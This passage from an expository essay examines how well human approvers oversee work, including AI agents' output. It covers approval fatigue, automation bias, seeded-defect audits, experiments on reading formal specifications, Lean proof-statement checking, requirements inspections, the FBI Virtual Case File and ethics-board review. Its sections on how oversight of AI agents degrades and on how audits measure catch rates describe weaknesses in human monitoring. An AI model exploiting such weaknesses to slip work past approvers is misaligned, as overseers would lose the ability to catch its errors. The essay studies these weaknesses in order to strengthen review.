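When people get too many prompts, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue. Some switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little. For example, even an attentive user could approve a request to run a setup script, because it looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Users who approve actions automatically may still be supervising the agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users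 let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often during complex tasks.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, can affect an approver's review of even the first draft. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be, and no patient depended on the answers. In a separate experiment, physicians did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert, so drafts by human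 subordinates may have a similar effect.

Another study in the review, more relevant to omissions, had ten breast-screening readers look at examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that people look less carefully where a draft gives them no cause for concern. People may also approve work they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

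Reviewers with AI help can find more on average while still failing on the cases that the AI gets wrong. Sánchez also reports a randomised trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women in which AI-supported reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the harm builds up over time: "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who only approves work gets less practice at doing it, loses track of the details and becomes less able to judge the next draft. A newcomer may never acquire the skill. They add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired approver will reward drafts that are confident and easy to skim. They reject the objection that people will adapt as they did to search engines, arguing that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through many steps,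 and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

Direct evidence of lost skill is limited. In the best example from Sánchez's review, 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers regularly do the underlying task without AI. For the refund manager, this would mean writing a specification herself now and then.

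### Auditing approvers with planted defects

An organisation can measure what share of errors its approvers catch by running a seeded-defect audit. An auditor plants errors in drafts before they reach the approver and counts how many the approver catches. US government investigators did something similar when they sent an ethics board a made-up study. If the approver passes a draft with planted errors, the auditor has to recall it before anyone acts on it.

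Many countries require airports to test their baggage screeners with planted threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in the output of AI agents in the same way, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the score.

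Estimating an approver's catch rate takes more planted errors than most organisations would expect. With n independent planted errors and a catch rate of c, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n). If an approver stops 12 of 20 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If she stops 60 of 100, the range is 50% to 69%. Reducing the margin to five percentage points takes nearly 400. An approver who reads five specifications a week, with an error planted in one of every ten, sees about 26 planted errors a year and would need almost four years to reach 100. Most audits can therefore measure a team's catch rate but not an individual's. Anthropic's study used only one planted error per tester, so its results can't show whether a seventh of the testers are always careful or all of them are careful a seventh of the time.

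The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones in the same drafts. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 9 are about 60% of the total, so there were about 15 and 6 remain. Because the 60% is uncertain, the number remaining could be from 3 to 14. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, as a clearly dangerous command probably is, even 14 may be too low.

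The false rejection rate is harder to measure because the auditor needs drafts that are certainly sound. An approver who rejects an apparently sound draft may have found a defect that the auditor missed.

Planted errors can change what approvers notice. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare letters and mixed in extra trials that contained a known target. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, the students found that letter more often in the ordinary trials but got no better at finding the other one. An audit that repeatedly removes refund limits from specifications may similarly teach approvers to look for missing limits. Its results would then overstate how well they catch other errors. A second reader can also improve detection. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states that inserting known cases "does not improve sensitivity over double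 screening", in which two people read every image.

Auditors can test whether a manager notices an omission by deleting a line from a good specification, such as the thirty-day condition in the refund list. But they can delete only what somebody has already thought to include. The limit on large refunds was never on the list, and an auditor who knew it belonged there would have told the manager to add it. Audits therefore can't measure the catch rate for omissions that nobody in the organisation has thought of. People discover those when something goes wrong, as the shop did when it paid the false claim, and even then they can't tell how many others remain.

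## Whether people can recognise a wrong specification

Many of the approvers described so far were busy, tired or bored, but a careful approver can also fail if she can't work out what a specification permits. The clearest tests of this use formal specifications, which state requirements in a logical language that a computer can check against a design, program or proof. A formal specification has one exact meaning, so researchers can say for certain whether a reader judged it correctly.

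### Rules for capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what must be true at which times. The blue team wins if it brings a flag home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

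- The specification is valid, because every plan that follows it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can follow it.
- It is invalid, because a plan can follow it and still lose.

Participants first had a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, and they earned money for each correct answer.

A simpler game shows what the task demands. A robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and loses if it ever comes within one space of a red player. Someone proposes this specification:

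F[0,30] (the robot is at the goal) **and** G[0,20] (the robot is more than one space from every red player)

F ("finally") means that the condition holds at some step in the window, and G ("globally") means that it holds at every step. A robot that goes straight to the goal and keeps clear of the red players follows both rules and wins. But a robot can keep its distance for 20 steps, pass too close to a red player at step 24 and reach the goal at step 28. That robot follows both rules and loses, so the specification is invalid. Changing the 20 to 30 makes it valid. If a red player stood next to the goal, no plan could follow the corrected rules.

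On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, and approving every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%, because half were valid. The second comparison is a little unfair to participants, because anyone who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason got no credit.

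Participants judged specifications valid more often than not, even those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias. They suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example above, the direct route wins and is easy to find, while no sensible player would choose the losing plan. The refund manager may have read her list the same way, picturing an ordinary refund and checking that it went through.

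Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the poor scores. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether a case showed the raw formula, an indented English translation or a decision tree, though participants preferred the English version. Accuracy also did not vary detectably with the length of the specification, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, or with how deeply its parts were nested.

People who knew more about formal methods, the branch of engineering that uses these languages, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident in both their right and their wrong answers. Across all participants, confidence was only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Asking approvers how sure they are would therefore do little to identify the approvals that need a second look.

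These results contradict the common claim that people can understand temporal-logic specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, but none had tested it on readers other than the authors.

### Making readers work through examples

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested, in a follow-up with 55 people, whether readers do better when they have to work out what a specification allows. Each participant judged ten specifications for the simpler game described above. A control group only read them, while two other groups had to draw plans on the grid before answering. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three winning plans that followed it, and to call it invalid, one losing plan that followed it. For one of these two groups, software rejected any plan that broke the rules.

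| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent.

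The rise in accuracy from 45% to 65% between the two experiments is not evidence that readers improved, because Hurley's participants had only two possible answers, valid and invalid, and guessing would have scored 50%. If people either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the options, they knew about 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. The second experiment's simpler game could explain that difference, although its specifications were longer, at 43 to 97 symbols. Its participants were also about as accurate on valid specifications as on invalid ones, with no significant difference, so affirmation bias may depend on the task.

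The drawings suggest why the exercise helped so little. People who wrongly approved a defective specification were more likely to have drawn plans that followed its rules than were people who rightly rejected it. The first group understood the rules, found three ways to win and concluded that the specification was safe. Some people in the second group probably reached the right answer by drawing a losing plan that the rules would have prevented. One participant deliberately looked for losing plans: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Finding defects requires that kind of search, and an approver who tries only a few likely cases may just become more comfortable with a bad specification.

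### What trained readers misunderstand

Most of the people in these experiments were new to temporal logic, but trained readers also misread it. Siu and colleagues review *Little Tricky Logic* (2023), in which Greenman and colleagues tested students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic, a relative of STL. Common mistakes included misunderstanding "finally" and "until", overlooking a "finally" or "globally" in the formula, and adding one that was not there. The ordinary English use of "until" can mislead readers, because "the robot waits until the door opens" suggests that the robot then stops waiting. The corresponding formula requires it to wait up to that moment but lets it do anything afterwards, including wait forever.

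Greenman's participants made many of these mistakes when translating English into formulas, but they did well at translating formulas into English. This gives some support to ratification, since it suggests that trained people read formulas more reliably than they write them. But a person can explain correctly what a formula means without noticing that it is the wrong formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed another part of the data, in which people judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in their own experiment, but people still had more trouble recognising sequences that broke a formula than sequences that satisfied it.

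Familiar subject matter can make a wrong specification harder to recognise. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a formula referred to real-world things, participants tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the formula. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. A manager who reads "refund" in a specification may likewise assume that her shop's usual refund practices apply, whether or not the text includes them.

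### Checking the statement of a theorem

Mathematics is a much more favourable case. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The statement of a theorem is the specification, and the proof is the work that has to meet it. A person who trusts the checking program has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but can skip the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. He produced the 17-million-line proof with Claude, the company's AI model. No person could review that much text in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the proof and its statement as correct.

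The statement itself takes two lines. It sets aside the number 1 and the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on), and for any other complex number s it requires that

ζ(s) = 0 only when s has real part 1/2.

This definition was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Its authors and reviewers were therefore independent of Alpöge and Claude. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the library has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors.

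The reviewers still had to make sure that the 17 million lines proved this statement and not a similar one. They put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it was identical to the theorem Alpöge had proved. A changed definition in Mathlib could also have altered the statement's meaning without altering its text. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by confirming that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. Several separate programs checked the proof itself.

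Even the two-line Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis had needed correction. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that explains the statement clause by clause, retells the story from Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis did not exclude s = 1, and two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. The mistake was harmless, but an expert had made it in a definition that he knew well.

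Artificial Wasteland also tests each clause by removing it. Without the exclusion of −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement is false, because zeta is 0 at −2, whose real part is not 1/2. Removing the exclusion of 1 changes nothing. Lean can prove both results, whereas the capture-the-flag readers had to work out such consequences in their heads.

Few statements are this easy to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two harder examples.

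| Statement | What a person has to check | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Two lines, with definitions from Mathlib | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| Classification of finite simple groups | A few lines, with about 5,600 lines of essential definitions from an AI-generated library | The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully |
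| Hodge conjecture | A statement that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib | Still a proposed addition to a collection of formal conjectures |

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures. Its formal statement takes only a few lines, but these rely on thousands of lines of definitions, so a reader who approves the statement is also approving the definitions. Similarly, a software requirement such as "the tool must comply with company policy" is only as easy to check as the policy.

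### Proving the wrong theorem

A successful proof is some evidence that the statement is right. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could complete a proof of it. For the classification of finite simple groups, the post calls the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. But a proof attempt exposes only mistakes that make a statement false. If a mistake makes the statement easier to prove, the proof still succeeds. Most omissions in ordinary specifications have the same effect. Leaving out the refund limit made the agent's task easier, and the tool passed all its tests.

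This happened with a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean within hours. Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion among Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, in which Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct. But Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easy one, from two 1997 problem collections, and its proof appeared to leave open the harder one from the original 1996 paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result.

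The formal statement appears to have matched the wording on the website, which in turn appears to have matched what Erdős wrote in 1997. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have written the problem down wrongly. If so, a human expert made the mistake in his own specification, and it went unnoticed for 28 years. Few people had a reason to look closely, and Bloom says he had copied the problem onto the site and moved on.

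Sometimes a reader could see that the checked code doesn't cover a paper's main result just by comparing two headings. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that it did.

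### Specifications written by people and by models

An approver who doubts her ability to check a formal specification could write one herself. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, compared human-written and AI-written specifications for 164 short programming problems. Researchers with several years of experience spent several person-weeks writing a specification for each problem and reviewing one another's work. Six AI models, the newest from late 2025, wrote specifications for the same problems.

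For each problem, a specification passed if an AI model proved that the specification allowed every correct input-output pair the model was given, and found no proof that it allowed any of ten incorrect pairs. There were about 756 correct pairs per problem on average. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

| Specifications that passed | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both the human one and one from a model | 29 |
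| Only the human one | 21 |
| Only one from a model | 30 |
| Neither | 84 |

The people's specifications therefore passed for 50 problems, and those of the six models together passed for 59. The best single model's passed for 46. A correct specification fails if the AI model can't find the proofs, so these counts don't give error rates. The six models together also had six attempts at each problem, while the people had one, and models have improved since. Still, the human and AI specifications often succeeded on different problems. Whether an approver writes the specifications herself or relies on a model, she could thus end up with some wrong ones that the other would have got right.

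One of the failures shows how a reader can miss a defect. The task was to return the longest string in a list, or the first if several were equally long. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that Rocq accepted as well-formed, but for a list containing "a" twice, it required 1 to be less than or equal to 0, so no answer could satisfy it. Yang and colleagues call the error subtle, but checking the specification against that two-item list reveals it immediately.

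### What makes a specification checkable

Short specifications are easier to check, but people can still misjudge them. Readers in both capture-the-flag experiments misjudged many specifications, even though each had fewer than 100 symbols. Definitions add to the length because readers must check every one the specification relies on, which is why the statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easier to check than that of the classification of finite simple groups.

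Familiar definitions help when many people have examined and used them, as with Mathlib's. Familiar words are less reliable because they can lead readers to assume a meaning that the text doesn't contain, as Vinter's participants did with formulas about real things.

A reader also needs to see what the specification implies in particular cases, especially those where it might fail. The list with two identical strings and the robot that brushes past a red player at step 24 are examples. Hurley's results suggest that readers often don't find such cases unaided, even when they have to draw examples. A computer can look for them if someone has defined failure precisely, as the rules of a game do.

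The reviewers of the Riemann proof also had the advantage of knowing precisely, independently of Alpöge and Claude, what the statement should mean. Mathematicians had been writing about the hypothesis for more than 160 years. The refund manager's list was short and used only words she knew, but she had no independent standard to compare it with.

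## What reviews of software requirements find and miss

Like the refund manager, most customers who approve software requirements read ordinary prose, which no computer can check the way Lean checks a theorem. Software engineers have spent half a century developing procedures to help people review such documents.

### From interview to baseline

Suppose the shop had hired a software company instead of using an AI agent. An analyst would interview the manager, the clerks who pay refunds and the accountants, then write numbered requirements. Engineers call the interviewing step elicitation. The programmers and testers who have to work from the draft would help review it. Once the manager signed it, it would become the baseline. Each new request would then go through change control, in which someone would estimate the cost and delay, and the shop and the software company would agree whether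 to make the change and who should pay.

Reviewers have to both verify and validate the requirements. Verification means checking whether the requirements are clear and consistent with one another, and later whether the finished program meets them. Validation means checking whether the requirements describe what the customer needs. An outside analyst can verify much of a document about a shop he has never visited, but only people who know the shop can validate it. The customer's signature is therefore supposed to certify that the document has been validated.

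The distinction affects who pays for mistakes. The contractor normally has to fix a program that does not do what the baseline requires, but if the program meets the baseline and the baseline is wrong, the customer has to ask for a change.

### Inspections and ways of reading

At IBM, Michael Fagan developed a formal review of designs and program code, called an inspection, in which each participant has a defined role. He described it in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), and other engineers later applied it to requirements. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari, 2026) outlines the usual steps. Someone plans the inspection, the author presents the document, and each inspector reads it alone. The inspectors then meet to discuss what they found, often more to rule out false alarms than to find new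 faults. According to O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*, inspectors concentrate on finding defects and leave the corrections for later.

Researchers have concentrated on how the inspectors should read. They have compared four main techniques:

- In ad hoc reading, inspectors get no procedure and rely on their own experience.
- In checklist-based reading, every inspector works through the same list of questions, such as what happens when data arrives faster than the system can process it.
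- In scenario-based reading, each inspector follows a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, and different inspectors look for different classes.
- In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the role of someone with a stake in the document. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) gives the example of a tester who considers how to derive test cases from the requirements.

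A short requirement shows how these techniques differ:

> The tool shall refund returned items within 14 days, paying the catalogue price to the card used for the purchase.

This requirement is ambiguous, because the 14 days could be the customer's deadline for returning the item or the shop's deadline for paying. It also contains an error, because a customer who paid $60 for a $100 coat in a sale would get $100 back. And it omits the supervisor's approval of large refunds.

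| Fault | Reading that would probably expose it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous deadline | Perspective-based, as a tester | She tries to write a test for a coat returned after 20 days and can't tell whether the tool should pay |
| Wrong price | Scenario-based, for incorrect amounts | The reader traces each payment to its source and finds that the sales record shows $60 |
| No approval of large refunds | Checklist-based, or perspective-based as the supervisor | The list asks who approves large payments, or the supervisor looks for her own part in the process and finds none |

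The tester could easily miss the wrong price because she takes the expected result from the requirement, as the refund agent did when it wrote its tests. She would write a test that expects $100. An ad hoc reader might find all three faults or none.

The omission is the hardest to plan for. A checklist helps only if someone has already thought of the question. Engineers usually build checklists from the faults of past projects. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) points out that readers may therefore miss whole classes of fault that nobody has recorded. Perspective-based reading has a similar weakness, because nobody will look for the supervisor's part in the process unless someone thinks of including her.

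### What the experiments found

Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published the best-known comparison of these techniques in 1995, with 48 graduate students in computer science as the readers. Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* reports a repetition with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company.

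Teams of three inspected two documents. One specified a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant (24 pages), and the other a car's cruise control (31 pages). Each person read alone for up to two hours, and the team then met for up to two hours to compile a single list of faults. The researchers did not plant any faults. They knew of 42 in the first document and 26 in the second, all of which came from the original texts or had crept in during adaptation. A team's detection rate is the share of these known faults that it reported. Averaging the team results gives these rates:

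| Technique | Student teams | Professional teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenario | 51% | 38% |

Scenarios produced the best results for both students and professionals, although Porter and Votta estimate that they addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered. Checklists were the industry standard, but teams that used them did no better than teams that read ad hoc. The figures for professionals are rough, because they come from only four inspections per technique. The students did better than the professionals, perhaps because they were taking a course in formal methods and most of each document was in a tabular notation that few companies use.

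A single reader finds less than a team. Porter and Votta give individual results for one team that read the cruise-control document ad hoc. Its members found 4, 6 and 7 of the 26 faults (15% to 27%), and the team reported 10 (38%). If the three had worked independently and every fault had been equally easy to find, they would have found about 14 different faults. Some faults are probably easier to find than others, so extra readers find some of the same ones again.

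The meetings did not help on balance. Professional teams found 5.0% of the faults for the first time at the meeting, but they failed to report another 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked the finder out of reporting a fault, or that the finder may have forgotten the details. They expect more faults to be lost this way in practice, where a week or two often passes between reading and meeting.

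Attempts to reproduce the advantage of scenarios have had mixed results. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997), an independent replication, found no evidence that scenarios improved performance. Porter and Votta's original scenarios gave readers detailed procedures and divided the faults among them. *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) compared scenarios with focused checklists among 43 graduate students. Both techniques assigned readers perspectives, but only the scenarios added active guidance. The guidance made no detectable difference, and the students preferred the checklists. If scenarios do help, it may be because they have readers look for different faults.

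Studies of perspective-based reading have also had mixed results. Among the experiments that Broccia and colleagues review, one with practitioners found it more effective than checklists for inspecting design diagrams. A similar experiment with students found almost no difference, with detection rates of 69% and 70%.

Those rates are much higher than Porter and Votta's. Broccia and colleagues cite a range of 50% to 90% for software inspections, including inspections of designs and code as well as requirements. Every rate depends on which faults the researchers knew about. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) found universal agreement that inspections are effective but uncertainty about their economics.

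Even a high detection rate leaves many specifications defective. Suppose a draft has five serious faults and reviewers have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They will find all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At the student scenario teams' rate of 51%, they would find all five about 3% of the time. An approver who sends this draft back because of two faults may sign the next version with the other three still in it. A high rate of catching defective drafts therefore doesn't show that the specifications she approves are free of serious faults.

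### Why omissions are hard to count

Porter and Votta separate omissions, such as missing functions or performance limits, from incorrect, ambiguous or inconsistent statements. Their detection rates combine the two groups, so they don't show which is harder to find. There is good reason to expect omissions to be harder, because a reader has no line on the page to check and no way of knowing when she has finished looking.

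Like audits that use planted errors, the experiments count only faults that somebody already knows about. An omission that the researchers and readers all overlooked did not lower anyone's detection rate, so the rates probably overstate the share of omissions that reviewers find. Some gaps become visible only when people try to use the system, or when their work changes.

### The Virtual Case File

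In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to modernise its agents' investigative software. After the attacks of 11 September the plan grew into the Virtual Case File, which would replace paper case files with electronic ones. FBI staff and SAIC began working out the requirements together in January 2002. By November, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005), FBI officials believed that the requirements were adequately defined, and SAIC began to build from them. Matthew Patton, a security engineer who left SAIC that month, described a requirements document of more than 800 pages that specified details such as the position and colour of buttons.

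SAIC delivered the first version in December 2003, and the FBI did not accept it. The FBI cancelled the project in March 2005, after spending about $163 million. It estimated that about $50 million of that had paid for services and hardware it could reuse.

The committee's investigators concluded that the requirements of November 2002, though long, were not detailed enough. Several FBI officials had told them that the baseline was good enough to build from, but another called its contents "abstract requirements", and yet another acknowledged that SAIC had had to interpret some of them. A long document can specify the colour of a button without specifying what should happen when someone presses it.

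The design also left out the processes behind the FBI's intelligence work, a large gap that the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, pointed out in 2004. That work had expanded after the design was well under way. Checking the requirements for consistency could not have revealed the gap, and to notice it, even a reader who knew the FBI well would have had to foresee how its job would change.

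A dispute over who should pay gives a rough idea of how much of the trouble came from the requirements. In January 2004 the government office that managed the contract sent SAIC a list of 17 deficiencies. One was that users could not search for people by specialty and job title. SAIC replied that some were changes, meaning that the FBI was asking for things that were not in the requirements. The office split the list into 65 issues and decided that 20 were changes and 45 were faults for SAIC to fix. SAIC later estimated that finishing the first delivery would cost $56.5 million, of which only $4.7 million was for changes. The office was not neutral, and unclear requirements may have caused some of the faults it blamed on SAIC. Even so, the figures suggest that much of the work would have remained even if the requirements had been perfect.

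The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), named eight causes of the delays and higher costs in the wider programme. One was poorly defined and evolving requirements. Others included weak contracts, unrealistic schedules and a lack of continuity in management. Fifteen key technology managers had worked on the programme since November 2001, ten of them as project managers. Outside engineers found 37 basic design flaws. In one, a backup server stood directly below the server it backed up, so a single spilled can of soda could disable both. A more careful review of what users needed would not have caught this flaw in the equipment's layout.

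The approval in November 2002 contributed to the failure because it let the work go ahead before the two sides had settled what would count as success. The FBI declined to write formal acceptance criteria, and one official described its attitude as "I'll know it when I see it". In December 2002 the contract set a delivery date a year away but included no firm checkpoints at which the FBI could stop the work. The requirements also kept changing after the approval. FBI officials discussed changes directly with SAIC, and the contracting officer did not always know. In 2005 the Inspector General's office still described the system as "without final requirements".

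The office recalled in *Sentinel Audit II* that it had advised the FBI to freeze the critical requirements before signing another contract and to make sure the contractor fully understood them. This would have reduced the confusion over what SAIC was supposed to build, but it would not have added the missing intelligence work, which a strict freeze could have made harder to add later.

The case also gives only weak support to the idea that approvers should write their own specifications. FBI agents spent months in sessions with the engineers, helping to create the requirements that the FBI was approving. The agents knew investigative work far better than SAIC did, and the requirements still proved inadequate.

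### Judging working software instead

Supporters of iterative development reply that customers should not have to judge a whole system from a document. Developers should build a small part, let people use it, and revise the requirements before building the next. Several FBI officials told the House Appropriations Committee's investigators that they would have preferred this to the "big bang" approach of delivering so much at once.

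The FBI's tests support the claim that people notice more when they can use the software. In March 2004 its staff invented several investigations and took each one through the delivered system, from opening the case to closing it. They found about 400 problems. Some of these were presumably programming faults, which nobody could have found by reading the requirements. But the staff could have taken the same imaginary cases through the requirements document in 2002, noting each point where the next step was unspecified.

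Seeing the software also changed what the agents asked for. SAIC showed them parts of the system during development, and by its count this led to roughly 400 change requests between December 2002 and December 2003. The company complained that the plans it was building from kept changing. The demonstrations revealed needs that the approved document had missed, but eight programming teams were already working towards a fixed delivery date. One late request for a navigation aid meant altering screens that the teams had already finished. Revising software takes less work when the first piece is small and little has been built on it.

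In its last attempt to save something from the project, the FBI asked SAIC to deliver only the part that let agents submit documents electronically for approval. This time the two sides rechecked the requirements, made few changes to them and set firm milestones. Both agreed that SAIC had delivered everything it was asked for, so the software passed verification. But when agents and analysts in New Orleans and at headquarters tried it between December 2004 and March 2005, about 70% of the users saw more deficiencies than benefits, which in their view meant it failed validation.

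This is one project with no comparison group, and the users were judging only part of the software, which still fed documents into the old system. They may have disliked that arrangement more than the requirements. The trial was also expensive, at about $17 million for some 250 users. Still, it gave the FBI a reason not to spend an estimated $22.7 million on extending the software to everyone, which the successful delivery alone would not have done.

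Diagrams of a planned system cost much less than a trial, but they are not a reliable substitute. Broccia and colleagues had 38 master's students inspect requirements with and without diagrams showing the sequence of events. The effect varied by student. Those who scored high on both working memory and mental rotation detected violations less accurately with the diagrams, though they explained the ones they found better. In two earlier experiments reviewed in the same paper, diagrams did not help readers correctly identify more faults, although in one of them readers with diagrams finished sooner.

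Trials also miss problems, because people mostly test what they do every day. A week with the refund tool would have shown the manager whether her clerks found the screens confusing. But it would probably not have included a false claim for several thousand dollars unless someone had thought to invent one.

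## How ethics boards review protocols written by researchers

The FBI approved its requirements without agreeing on how it would judge the result. A US ethics board has less freedom, because federal regulations list the questions it must settle before it approves a study. In 1972 the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with the disease long after it became the standard treatment. Two years later Congress required ethics boards for research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). By 2021 about 2,300 boards were reviewing federally regulated research in the United States, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

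### From application to decision

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new sleeping pill on residents of a nursing home. She sends the board her protocol, the consent form that residents will sign, and a summary of earlier findings about the drug. Some boards also ask for her CV and medical licence. The type of study determines who reviews it.

| Route | Typical studies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
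| Exempt | Anonymous surveys | Someone who knows the regulations well, but not the researcher |
| Expedited | Certain studies no riskier than daily life or a routine check-up | One experienced board member |
| Full board | Riskier studies and experimental drugs or devices | A meeting of most of the members, including at least one non-scientist |

The sleeping pill goes to the full board because it is an experimental drug. The members have to apply the criteria in the Common Rule, the regulations that HHS shares with 19 other federal departments and agencies. For this study, seven of the criteria raise questions such as these:

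- Minimising risk: would a lower starting dose answer the question with fewer falls?
- Comparing risks and benefits: do the possible gains justify the falls that remain?
- Fair selection: why test only nursing-home residents, when people of all ages sleep badly?
- Informed consent: does the form mention falls?
- Safety monitoring: who will count the falls, and how many would stop the study?
- Privacy: who will see the residents' medical records?
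- Protecting vulnerable people: what happens if a resident has dementia?

The regulations name only the general subjects, so somebody in the room still has to know that sleeping pills can make old people fall.

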